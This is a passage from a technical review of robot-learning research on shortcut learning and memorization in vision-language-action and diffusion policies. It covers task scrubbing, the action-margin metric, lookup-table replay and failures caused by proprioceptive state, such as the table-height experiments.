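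A banana demonstration thus becomes a watermelon demonstration with the banana's camera and tablecloth. The recorded arm motion stays the same.

The team did the same in SIMPLER with 242 successful runs by pretrained policies, 116 from the RT-1 environment and 126 from Bridge. They fine-tuned π0 on either the original or the edited images for 2,500 steps, then tested it on new combinations of object and scene. Editing reduced the shortcut degree from 1.0 to 0.68 in SIMPLER and from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm. So π0 still took the shortcut most of the time in SIMPLER, where the team simplified the editing.

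On the real arm, the edits both broke the link between fruit and scene and added a second object to the table. In the original recordings, the arm could succeed by picking up whatever fruit was there, as in Vo and colleagues' demonstrations with a single grocery item. The edited images were the first to require a choice between two objects. Adding distractors without swapping the targets would have shown how much each change contributed.

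The results also don't show whether the edited data made π0 better at finishing the tasks. Xing and colleagues report only the shortcut degree for this experiment, because precise segmentation and inpainting are difficult across different robots and backgrounds. Reusing the original motion could also cause problems, since a grasp that suits a banana may not work on a watermelon.

### From two tasks to a million episodes

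The controlled experiments are good evidence that fragmented data can cause shortcuts, but the evidence that fragmentation caused the coke can failure is less direct. Xing and colleagues didn't train a policy on a less fragmented version of OXE, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified which correlations OXE-trained policies exploit. They also haven't tested their augmentations at OXE's scale, where the compute required and the artifacts would matter more.

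They also cite developers' choices of training data as support. The RT-X models used only 11 heavily filtered OXE sub-datasets. Other researchers improved performance by giving less weight to fragmented sub-datasets and more to cohesive ones. The developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE and collected data in which they held some factors fixed and varied others systematically. These choices fit the theory, but developers may also have avoided OXE because of poor demonstrations or unsuitable robots.

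Xing and colleagues advise fixing the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary, and varying the important ones independently of each other. Fixing the camera position, for example, prevents a policy from using it to identify the task, but it also means the policy isn't trained to work from other positions.

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Eye*, describe the spatial generalization of VLAs as still fragile and propose a new way of collecting demonstrations to improve it. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) proposes measuring which factors a policy favors and then collecting more demonstrations of the underrepresented ones. This could help a laboratory choose which pairings of task and camera to record first, since ten tasks and ten cameras already make 100 pairings and recording them all quickly becomes impractical.

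## Why some models follow the camera and others the instruction

Gerigk and colleagues compared seven VLAs trained on the same demonstrations. Following Xing and colleagues' design, they gave each of two LIBERO-Spatial tasks its own camera viewpoint, and made three versions of the dataset with a small, medium or large difference between the viewpoints. They trained every model on each version. When they tested the models with one task's instruction and the other task's viewpoint, some almost always did the task that matched the camera, while others almost never did.

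### Same demonstrations, different behavior

The comparison centers on SmolVLA. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, describe a model with 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert. Its frozen vision-language backbone is SmolVLM2. Its action expert first trains on about 23,000 episodes that robot owners have shared publicly. Gerigk and colleagues compared it with π0, π0.5 and four variants:

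- SmolVLA-VLM has the same backbone but starts with an untrained action expert.
- SmolVLA-V1 uses SmolVLM1, an earlier backbone.
- SmolVLA-PG uses PaliGemma, the backbone of π0.
- SmolVLA-Qwen uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

SmolVLA took no shortcuts at any of the three viewpoint differences. Gerigk and colleagues also describe SmolVLA-VLM as free of shortcuts, but over three training runs with the largest viewpoint difference its shortcut rate averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. One run near 50% and two near zero would produce those figures. The PaliGemma variant was the most susceptible to shortcuts of the four models. Qwen2.5-VL has the best general benchmark scores of these backbones, but its variant had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate.

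The paper concludes that neither backbone size nor general ability predicts susceptibility. Four backbones are too few to settle this, and the two largest did worst. But small models can also be susceptible. MiniVLA, which is much smaller than π0, took the shortcut in 100% of crossed episodes.

Evidence on ordinary task success supports the same conclusion. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot policies using the same simple recipe. The models' scores on general question answering correlated with robot performance on one simulated benchmark but not on two others. Freezing the vision encoder lowered PaliGemma's success on one benchmark from 55% to 13%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 48% to 24%. If Gerigk and colleagues' variants kept SmolVLA's frozen backbone, freezing may have handicapped both variants. But it can't fully explain PaliGemma's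 result, because π0 almost always took the shortcut too.

The action expert's earlier training matters too. In another simulated test, where the background revealed the task, SmolVLA never took the shortcut and SmolVLA-VLM always did. The two models share a frozen backbone, so the difference must come from pretraining the action expert. Shukor and colleagues' pretraining recordings vary widely in camera position, robot and task, which may have encouraged the model to rely on the instruction. But more robot data isn't enough by itself, since π0 had 10,000 hours of it. Models with the same backbone can also behave differently. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) compares three π policies built on PaliGemma and finds that only π0.5 shifts toward an object that has moved.

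### The action margin

Running thousands of crossed episodes is slow, so Gerigk and colleagues looked for a measure that needs no robot motion. For each training episode, they ran the model once on the first image and averaged the final-layer vectors of its action tokens into a single vector $h$.

Take again the example in which camera A filmed every cup demonstration and camera B every sponge demonstration. Averaging $h$ over each trained pairing gives two reference points. The researchers then pair camera B's images with the cup instruction. For this crossed input, $c_{\text{task}}$ is the reference point that shares its instruction (cup, camera A), and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the one that shares its camera (sponge, camera B). The action margin is

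$$m=\frac{\|h-c_{\text{task}}\|_2-\|h-c_{\text{cue}}\|_2}{\|c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\|_2}.$$

If the reference points are 10 units apart and $h$ is 8 units from the task's point and 4 from the cue's, the margin is $(8-4)/10=0.4$, which suggests a shortcut. If the distances were 3 and 9, $h$ would be closer to the instructed task's point and the margin would be $-0.6$. The margin always lies between −1 and 1.

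Across the 21 combinations of seven models and three viewpoint differences, the margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Without ties, this would mean that the two measures ranked about 92% of the pairs of combinations in the same order. The correlation is strong, but the 21 points aren't independent, because each model contributes three and all of them come from the same two tasks. The margin also can't predict success, since SmolVLA failed most crossed episodes without taking the shortcut.

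### Where the cue enters the network

Gerigk and colleagues next used the margin to trace the shortcut through the layers. In a transformer, each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted average, and the weights are called attention. Attention knockout sets some of these weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The team blocked the action tokens' attention to one source at a time (the image, the instruction, the robot's state or the other action tokens), in one layer at a time, and calculated

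$$\Delta m=m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{knockout}}.$$

Suppose the margin is 0.4. If it drops to 0.1 without the image, then $\Delta m=0.3$, and attention to the image was promoting the shortcut. If it rises to 0.7 without the instruction, then $\Delta m=-0.3$, and attention to the instruction was counteracting the shortcut.

In the reported results for π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA, attention to the image in early layers moved the action tokens toward the cue. In SmolVLA, later layers then used the instruction to move the tokens back toward the right task, so a robust policy can pick up the misleading cue and still act correctly. In the models more prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak, and later layers sometimes added to the error.

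Knockout blocks attention between two positions in a layer, but it doesn't remove information that passed between them in earlier layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) acknowledges this limitation in its own use of the method. In a VLA, image tokens may also carry information from the instruction, as Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found for π0.5 in *VLA-Trace*. Part of what looks like an effect of the image could therefore come from the instruction.

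### Language share

To follow the balance between image and instruction during training, Gerigk and colleagues define a second measure. They draw a line through the two reference points and measure how far $h$ moves along it, on average, when they change only the instruction ($S_L$) or only the camera's images ($S_V$):

$$\text{language share}=\frac{|S_L|}{|S_L|+|S_V|}.$$

If changing the instruction moves $h$ by 2 units and changing the images moves it by 8, the language share is 0.2.

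With equal numbers of images from each camera, $S_L+S_V$ always equals the distance between the reference points. If the crossed inputs also fall on the line between those points, the average action margin is exactly $1-2\times\text{language share}$, or 0.6 in this example. The two measures can differ only because real representations stray from the line, so the language share doesn't independently confirm the action margin.

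The name "language share" can be confusing because *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) uses it for a measure of behavior, the fraction of a policy's successes that disappear when the policy receives a different task's instruction.

### Task scrubbing

If the instruction arrives too late or too weakly to correct the cue, training could make the cue less convenient to use. Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier to the visual part of the network:

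1. The vision encoder and projector turn the camera images into tokens $v_1,\dots,v_N$, and the method averages them into one vector, $\bar v=\frac1N\sum_i v_i$.
2. A two-layer classifier predicts from $\bar v$ which task the images belong to. Its error is $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$.
3. Training combines this error with the usual imitation loss, using a weight $w$: $\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$.
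4. A gradient-reversal layer sits between $\bar v$ and the classifier. It leaves values unchanged on the way forward and multiplies gradients by −1 on the way back, a device from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015).

The classifier's own weights therefore change to make its predictions better, while the visual weights $\theta_v$ change to make them worse:

$$\theta_v\leftarrow\theta_v-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{action}}}{\partial\theta_v}-w\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_v}\right),$$

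where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This requires visual weights that can change. SmolVLA's are frozen, so the team added a small trainable adapter, which starts with an output of zero and so leaves the visual tokens as they were.

Scrubbing keeps changing the cue instead of erasing it. Suppose a visual feature is high for camera A and low for camera B, and the classifier learns that high means cup. The reversed gradient then lowers the feature for camera A and raises it for camera B until this rule fails. The classifier learns a new rule, and the features shift again. The action expert has to learn from the same shifting features, while the instruction for each task stays the same, so the instruction becomes the easier signal to learn from.

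The measurements fit this account. During training, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below. With two tasks, accuracy below chance means the information about the task is still there, because swapping the answers of a classifier that is wrong 80% of the time makes it right 80% of the time. After training, new linear classifiers could still consistently identify the task from the visual tokens. The language share rose sharply with scrubbing but stayed too low or fell without it.

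*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports a similar gap when using gradient reversal to hide an author's race from a text classifier. The classifier trained to detect race inside the training loop scored 49%, but one trained afterwards on the same representations scored 56%. The paper warns against trusting this method to remove information. A robot policy only has to stop relying on the cue, so the leftover information does less harm. It could still matter if someone later fine-tuned the policy on similar data without scrubbing, since the cue would again be a stable signal. Gerigk and colleagues didn't test this.

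### Results with viewpoints, backgrounds and colors

The team tested two cues in simulation, the camera viewpoint in LIBERO, at the largest difference in viewpoint, and the background in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. In the RoboTwin task, the robot had to put a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. Every leftward demonstration had a brown background, and every rightward one had a white background. Figures are averages over three training runs, given first without scrubbing and then with it. "Ordinary success" is success on the pairings of cue and task used in training.

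| Model | Viewpoint: crossed success | Shortcut rate | Ordinary success | Background: crossed success | Shortcut rate | Ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73% | 0 → 0% | 62 → 74% | 5 → 86% | 0 → 0% | 98 → 95% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64% | 45 → 0% | 37 → 66% | 0 → 83% | 100 → 0% | 90 → 89% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64% | 17 → 0% | 34 → 66% | 0 → 45% | 100 → 0% | 95 → 50% |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26% | 100 → 0% | 50 → 44% | – | – | – |
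| π0 | 0 → 48% | 99 → 0% | 70 → 69% | 0 → 62% | 100 → 0% | 94 → 85% |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28% | 100 → 28% | 66 → 45% | 0 → 39% | 100 → 39% | 97 → 57% |

SmolVLA improved greatly even though it had no shortcuts to remove. With the unfamiliar background, it chose the correct arm but failed to finish the task, so the cue must have been disrupting its movements rather than its choice of task.

Some of the gain in the SmolVLA family may come from the adapter, which adds trainable weights to a frozen visual pathway. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much policies can gain from visual training, so the adapter could explain why ordinary success in LIBERO rose by 12 to 32 points. Testing the adapter without the reversed gradient would separate their effects, but Gerigk and colleagues don't report that test. The π0 results are clearer evidence for scrubbing, because the shortcut rate fell from 99% to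 0% with almost no change in ordinary success.

A physical ALOHA robot, which also has two arms, had to place a cup on a left or right target. All 100 demonstrations for the left target used a purple cup, and all 100 for the right target used a green one. In a harder version, the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background.

| Cue | Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Ordinary success |
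|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup color | SmolVLA | 77.5 → 95% | 0 → 2.5% | 95 → 95% |
| Cup color | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5 → 87.5% | 17.5 → 0% | 95 → 90% |
| Color and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5 → 92.5% | 27.5 → 0% | 100 → 97.5% |
| Color and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 0 → 100% | 100 → 0% | 100 → 97.5% |

Each crossed-success rate comes from 40 trials of a single trained policy, but the towel's effect is too large to be chance. It also shows that SmolVLA's resistance to shortcuts has limits, since the model took none in either simulator but did take them when the cue was more conspicuous.

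### Failures and the choice of weight

Scrubbing worked least well on π0.5. With the viewpoint cue, one of three training runs still took the shortcut in most crossed episodes, and average ordinary success fell by 21 points. With the background cue, average ordinary success fell by 40 points and the shortcut rate remained at 39%. SmolVLA-VLM's ordinary success fell by 45 points on the same test.

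The weight $w$ has to suit both the model and the task. Suppose that, for some visual parameter, the gradient of the action loss is 0.3 and the gradient of the classifier's loss is 0.2. With $w=0.5$, the net gradient is $0.3-0.5\times0.2=0.2$, and training still improves the actions. With $w=2$, it is $0.3-2\times0.2=-0.1$, and the update makes the actions worse. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a weight of 5 left one text classifier at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

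Gerigk and colleagues used values of the weight $w$ from 0.175 to 12. For SmolVLA-V1, they used 1 in LIBERO and 0.175 in RoboTwin. They chose each simulation value with a single training run, partly based on crossed success, so the simulated results are probably somewhat optimistic. This is less of a concern for the physical results, because the team reused the LIBERO values. A developer who doesn't know what the cue is can't run the crossed tests needed to tune $w$, and the team lists tuning it from ordinary data alone as an open problem.

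Scrubbing could also remove visual information that the task needs, because the classifier learns from anything that distinguishes the tasks, whether or not it's relevant. In Gerigk and colleagues' RoboTwin and ALOHA tests, the scenes for the two tasks differed mainly in the planted cue. But if one task's images always contain a banana and the other's a watermelon, the classifier can use the fruit to tell the tasks apart, and the reversed gradient will disturb the features that the policy needs to find the fruit. The team tested only pairs of tasks, and this problem could grow with more tasks and more varied objects.

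Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) found this kind of damage in earlier work on imitation, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They trained simulated walking robots that tended to repeat their previous action. Removing all information about that action also removed information needed for the next one. They therefore gave the adversarial classifier the correct next action as well, so that training no longer favored removing information the two actions shared. In one environment, this lowered the error in predicting the next action by about a third compared with removing all information about the previous action.

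That fix probably wouldn't carry over directly to task scrubbing. A motion to the left already shows that the task is the leftward one, so a classifier given the correct action could identify the task without the image. The reversed gradient would then do little to remove the visual cue.

### Penalizing attention and masking tokens

A simpler method is to penalize the action tokens' attention to the image. Gerigk and colleagues added the average of this attention to the loss, which raised the language share above 90% in every model they tried. SmolVLA then succeeded in 67% of crossed LIBERO episodes, close to the 73% with scrubbing. But π0 succeeded in only 3% and took the shortcut in 68%, and π0.5 took it in 79%. A high language share on the first image therefore doesn't guarantee that the instruction determines what the arm does, at least when training has targeted attention directly.

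*SCAP* instead hides random image and instruction tokens while pretraining the action expert, and uses a small linear model to explain why this should help. In this model, ordinary training again favors the stronger signal, so a visual cue twice as strong as the instruction supplies 80% of the prediction. Random masking sometimes leaves only the instruction visible, so the instruction's weight has to grow. If each signal stays visible 70% of the time, long masked pretraining followed by ordinary training lowers the cue's share to about 45%.

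The paper tested this on four simulated tasks by editing the instruction in a familiar scene. Policies with masked pretraining carried out the old goal in 12% of episodes, compared with 32% for policies trained on full inputs throughout. Some of that difference could come from the extra training stage. A version with the same number of stages, which hid either the whole image or the whole instruction, carried out the old goal in 23% of episodes.

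*SCAP* also warns against pretraining without images. If the robot must pick the cup that matches the plate's color, for example, the instruction is useful only together with the image. In the paper's mathematical model, pretraining on either input alone can shut down the part of the network that combines them, and later training on both can't restore it. On a real robot, policies pretrained without images succeeded in 45% of 60 trials, compared with 52% for ordinary training and 77% for random masking. But policies pretrained without instructions succeeded in 63%, so leaving out one input doesn't always hurt in practice.

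## Replayed trajectories: the cup-grasping and table-height experiments

Most of the shortcuts so far affect which task or object the policy selects. A policy can also take a shortcut in its motion, by replaying a demonstrated path instead of adapting it to the current scene. Two experiments from 2025 tested for this on real arms, one by placing a cup at positions between the demonstrated ones and the other by raising and lowering the table.

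### Thirty cup positions

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why diffusion policies work well on real robots despite overfitting, which usually hurts a network. These policies often have over 100 million parameters and only 50 to 200 demonstrations to learn from, and developers keep training them well past the point where the error on held-out data starts to rise. The paper's hypothesis is that the policy memorizes the demonstrated actions and, at run time, matches the current image to the most similar training image and outputs the actions that went with it, like a lookup table.

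They recorded 30 demonstrations of an arm grasping a cup, one for each of 30 evenly spaced positions, and left an empty square in the middle of the workspace. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. To measure replay, they compared each path $\tau^{(r)}$ that the policy produced with the closest demonstrated path $\tau^{(1)}$ and the second closest, $\tau^{(2)}$. Their similarity score is

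$$\mathcal S = 1-\frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})},$$

where $s$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths.

Suppose the two closest demonstrations are 6 cm apart. An exact replay of one scores $1-0/6=1$, and a path halfway between them scores $1-3/6=0.5$. If the cup is at the center of a 6 cm square formed by four training positions, a path that goes to the cup ends about 4.2 cm from each of them, so it scores about $1-4.2/6=0.3$. A score near 1 with the cup there is strong evidence of replay. But the score barely changes with small corrections, since a path shifted 3 mm toward the cup would still get 0.95. It also doesn't measure whether the arm grasps anything, and He and colleagues don't claim that the replayed actions were effective.

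Scores near 1 at the 30 training positions prove little, because any policy that fits its training data well must reproduce the demonstrations there. The other tests are more informative:

- **In-between positions.** With the cup between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of blending them.
- **Moving cups.** The team slowly moved the cup from one training position to another through the empty square, and also out of the fixed camera's view. The policy's paths still closely resembled demonstrated ones.
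- **Distractors.** With the cup at a training position, they added objects such as a roll of tape and a hammer, or changed the lighting. The score stayed close to 1.
- **Cats and dogs.** They replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a path from the training set.

With the cup at a training position, the policy replayed the correct demonstration in five of seven altered scenes. When the images were unfamiliar, it tended to default to one or two particular demonstrations. An operator would get little warning of this, because the motion would look as smooth as usual.

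### An explicit lookup table

If the network works like a lookup table, a real lookup table should do about as well. He and colleagues built one called ALT (Action Lookup Table):

1. An image network pretrained on ordinary photographs turns the two camera images, and optionally the gripper's pose, into a short vector.
2. Contrastive training refines this network. It makes two randomly altered copies of each recorded frame, pulls their vectors together, and pushes the vectors of different frames apart.
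3. ALT stores the vector of every recorded frame, along with its demonstration and its place in that demonstration.
4. At run time, ALT finds the stored vector most similar to the current one and executes the actions that followed it in the recording. If even the best match falls below a threshold, the arm switches to a safe fallback behavior.

| Policy | Completed grasps, training positions | Time per prediction | Model size |
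|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 100% | 2.65 s | 5.3 GB |
| ALT | 100% | 0.009 s | 45.5 MB |
| Nearest match on raw pixels | 63% | 0.09 s | – |

ALT thus needs 0.34% of the time and 0.85% of the memory. The speedup depends partly on the implementation, since 2.65 seconds is slow even for a policy that removes noise in many steps. The last row shows that retrieving the correct demonstration doesn't guarantee a successful grasp. Matching raw pixels retrieved the correct one every time, but the arm completed only 63% of the grasps. Small deviations during the motion may have caused pixel matching to select the wrong moment in the recording.

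The threshold for ALT's warning system is hard to set. Without pose input, ALT flagged all seven altered scenes as unfamiliar at a similarity threshold of 0.9, but only two at 0.75. Adding the gripper's pose at the 0.9 threshold made ALT accept two of the scenes it had flagged, probably because a hammer on the table changes the image but not the pose. Contrastive training separates frames by whatever distinguishes them, with no information about which object matters, so if a towel had moved along with the cup, ALT could have used the towel to choose a path.

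### When memorizing helps

He and colleagues think memorization helps when demonstrations are scarce. A blend of two distant demonstrations may be a bad motion, like the average path that runs into the block, whereas a recorded motion has worked at least once. The policy can still react to changes because it does a new lookup after each chunk and can switch to another demonstration.

A toy problem illustrates the role of data. A large diffusion network trained on a few points from a star-shaped outline mostly reproduced those points, though such networks sometimes filled in short gaps between neighboring points. When trained on 100,000 points, the network learned the whole star. Robot demonstrations rarely cover the possible motions that densely.

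He and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from another experiment than it supports. They set aside a third of their data and found that the held-out loss was lowest after about 650 training steps. The policy still made large errors on the training actions at that point, so they conclude that overfitting is necessary. But the result could also mean that the held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop training, much as Liu and colleagues found that the cloning loss can be a poor guide to success.

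The real-world evidence comes from one grasping task with 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues say that ALT's performance on larger datasets is unknown. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the later conference version of the study (2026), shows that sparse data doesn't force every policy to memorize. Of three policies trained on the same data, Diffusion Policy memorized, ACT interpolated between demonstrations but handled unfamiliar scenes poorly, and GR00T, which had extensive pretraining, interpolated and was robust. In their conference slides, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behavior in unfamiliar scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorization.

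*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) partly confirms the hypothesis. Its diffusion policies, trained on sparse data, mostly output actions very close to training actions, while fresh samples from the demonstrator were almost never that close. This retrieval declined as conditions moved away from those in training, fastest for the policy trained on one action per condition. The cup experiment also had one demonstration per position, but its policy kept replaying training trajectories in unfamiliar scenes. The tasks and measures differ, so it's unclear how general that persistence is.

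Other work suggests that these policies may not need the full diffusion method. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a lightweight two-step regression that performed essentially as well as flow-matching policies. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) skips training and computes each denoising step from the nearest stored demonstrations. One setting controls how much the policy blends actions. At small values the policy reproduces the recordings, and at large values it smooths the motion too much.

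### One table height

In the cup experiment, images determined which path the arm replayed. A policy can also use the arm's own position for this. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, fine-tuned π0 to pick up a pen and put it in a pen holder, using 300 demonstrations on a table 80 cm high. They then tested it at three heights:

| Version of π0 | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
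|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioceptive state | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| With state, shifted by hand to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| With state, plus random noise of up to 5 cm on its height | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| Without state | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Without state, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The first four versions used one ordinary wrist camera, and all five also had an overhead camera.

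The second row shows that the height reading caused the failures. On the 72 cm table, for example, adding 8 cm to the reading makes it 80 cm when the gripper is at the tabletop, as in training. This correction alone raised success from 0 to 30 out of 30 at both new heights, so the images must have been good enough for the task.

In the same row, the state was still useful once its zero point moved with the table, which complicates the case for removing the state. At 90 cm, the policy with this corrected state succeeded in every trial, while the policy without state, using the same cameras, succeeded in 17.

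### How a pose can index a path

All demonstrations took place at one table height, so the gripper's height always indicated how far the task had progressed. A reading of 82 cm meant the gripper was 2 cm above the table and should soon close. On a 72 cm table, the same reading means the gripper is still 10 cm above the table, so a policy that relies on the reading would grasp at air. On a 90 cm table, the gripper would hit the surface before the reading dropped to 82 cm. Zhao and colleagues infer from success rates that the policy uses the absolute pose to find its place in a memorized path. Unlike He and colleagues, they didn't compare the failed motions with individual demonstrations.

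In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) suggest why training favors the state. When a gripper closes, the image changes by only a few pixels, but the reading for the gripper's opening changes a lot. The state therefore reduces the loss faster, and the visual part of the network learns less.

One experiment had a vision-only policy assemble parts in simulation and replaced its actions for ten time steps with those of a policy that also had the state. The swap did little harm during steady motion but noticeable harm when the arm had to change its motion and locate a target, which is when vision matters most.

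The state can also mislead a policy that hasn't memorized any path. People steer the arm toward the object, so the arm's position is evidence of where the object is. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how simulated policies combine this evidence with a noisy reading of the object's position. If the reading shifts, the policy's target shifts by a fraction

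$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in the reading and $V$ is the variance of the error in the position inferred from the arm. In a nut-assembly task, diffusion policies acted as if the inferred position had a typical error of about 6.5 mm. With 12 mm of noise in the reading, the formula gives $6.5^2/(6.5^2+12^2)\approx0.23$, which matches the measured 23%. Malili's tests ruled out memorized object placements as the explanation.

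This inference is sound on the demonstrations, where a person who can see the object controls the arm. In deployment, the policy controls the arm, so the arm's position reflects the policy's earlier predictions and adds no independent evidence. If the object reading has a lasting error, the arm moves toward the wrong place, and its position then appears to confirm the reading. In all 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks, such an error had more influence in deployment than expected from $\alpha$.

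### Relative motions and a full view

Zhao and colleagues fix this by training the policy without proprioceptive state, but this works only if two other conditions hold. First, the policy must output gripper movements relative to the gripper's current pose. An absolute target such as "go to a height of 82 cm" would reintroduce the training height through the output.

Relative changes in joint angles don't work either, because their effect depends on the arm's posture. Raising a single 50 cm link by 10 degrees lifts its tip by 8.7 cm if the link starts horizontal, but by only 3.7 cm if it starts at 60 degrees. A policy without state input isn't given the posture, so it can't output the right joint change for a new table height. In the experiment, all four kinds of action gave perfect scores in the training setup. Relative gripper movements still succeeded 98% of the time when the table height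 changed and 58% when the pen holder's position changed, while the other three kinds never succeeded in either case.

The second condition is that the cameras show everything relevant to the task. With a narrow view, the policy may lose sight of the pen holder and have nothing to guide the next movement. Zhao and colleagues varied the cameras on π0 without state:

| Cameras | Success at new table heights | Success with pen holder moved 5 or 10 cm |
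|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 22% | 13% |
| Overhead and one ordinary wrist camera | 87% | 27% |
| Overhead and two ordinary wrist cameras | 92% | 40% |
| Overhead and one wide-angle wrist camera | 92% | 50% |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98% | 58% |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

Small differences here probably mean little. The second row shows 87% success at new heights, but the earlier results for what seems to be the same setup were 47 successes in 60 trials, or 78%.

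Removing the overhead camera has a much larger effect. The pen holder never moved during training, so it always appeared in the same part of the overhead image, and moving it made that image unfamiliar. A wrist camera travels with the gripper and can get the same close-up view wherever the holder stands. In harder tests, removing the overhead camera raised success from 0% to 100% on a 100 cm table, and from 0% to 80% with the holder moved 20 cm. However, with only wrist cameras, an object may start out of the robot's view.

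### Results on other tasks

In Zhao and colleagues' real-world tasks, removing the state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new table heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. The height average covers three pick-and-place tasks. The horizontal average also includes two harder tasks, for which the team collected 10,000 demonstrations. Success at folding a shirt after one or both robot arms were moved 15 cm rose from 18% to 83%. Success at fetching a bottle from a shifted refrigerator with a whole-body robot rose from 12% to 78%. Both robots used ordinary wrist cameras.

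Removing the state also helped policies other than π0. On the pen task, it raised success at new heights from 0% to 93% for ACT and from 0% to 87% for Diffusion Policy. Policies without state also adapted faster to another robot. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on a new two-armed robot, π0 folded shirts 70% of the time without state and 33% with it.

Measures short of removing the state helped less. With two wide-angle cameras, adding noise to the state gave 63% success at new heights, compared with 98% without state. Collecting demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm gave only 12%, but both test heights lay outside that range, so this doesn't show that demonstrations over a wider range would fail.

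Standard benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem, because the arm's position is a reliable cue as long as the test scenes match the training scenes. On LIBERO, π0 averaged 93.8% success with state input and 94.5% without it.

Removing the state also has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues warn that policies relying only on vision may need more fine-tuning when the background changes. In two-armed robots, an idle arm can move unexpectedly when its camera's view is unfamiliar.

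### When the arm still needs its state

Some information isn't visible. *Mind the Gap* (2026) includes a task in which a robot sorts identical-looking objects by weight. The robot has no force sensor, but the difference between commanded and actual motion depends on the load, so a policy that receives both can tell the objects apart. The same signals also helped policies insert plugs and wipe surfaces.

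Lu and colleagues point to two other cases: threading, which requires great precision, and pushing an object to a goal partly hidden by a wall. They propose keeping the state but limiting how much the network learns from it at critical moments. Their method, GAP, estimates the probability $\rho$ that the arm is changing from one motion to another, then multiplies each update to the state-processing part of the network by $1-\rho$. When $\rho=0.9$, that part learns at a tenth of its usual rate, which leaves more of the error for the visual part to correct.

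Across eight simulated tasks, success averaged 73% with vision only, 63% with vision and state, and 81% with GAP. In threading, the rates were 44%, 33% and 53%. Even there, adding state without GAP lowered success, so state helped only when training kept the policy from neglecting vision. Randomly masking the state averaged 73%, no better than removing it. *SLA* found a larger benefit from partly withholding the state, so the best approach seems to depend on the task and the policy.

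In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real robot close its gripper too early, so that its state suggested it held a cup when it didn't. π0 carried on to the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials, much as RDT-1B poured food where there was no bowl. When the team set the state input to zero, π0 carried on without the cup in only 17 trials and went back for it in the other 33, but its success rate in normal conditions fell from 70% to 40%. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar input, since Zhao and colleagues' policies performed almost as well in familiar conditions when trained without state.

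A third option is to keep the state but change its reference point. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, trained ACT on 2,500 demonstrations of a robot that slides along two rails to pick up fallen bottles on store shelves and stand them upright. They compared three ways of representing its position on the rails:

| Rail position | Actions on the rails | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
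|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Relative to the start of the episode | Relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% |
| Not given | Relative to the start of each chunk | 20% | 20% |

The absolute version moved so dangerously in new positions that the team stopped those tests and scored them as failures. Without the rail position, the policy was less precise, but its success rate didn't fall in new positions. This is only a partial test of Zhao and colleagues' remedy, because the policy kept the absolute angles of its other joints and had no extra cameras.

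Measuring from the start of the episode works if the robot starts in about the same place relative to its target. If someone lowers the table and the arm starts where it always did, the relative reading is as misleading as the absolute one. Measuring from the object avoids this. *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026) shows the difference by rotating the coordinate system while leaving the simulated scene unchanged. A policy with absolute poses succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without rotation and in none after rotations of 45 and 90 degrees. A policy that received the object's pose relative to the gripper succeeded in 7 of 10 at every angle. But a real robot would have to estimate the object's pose from its cameras.

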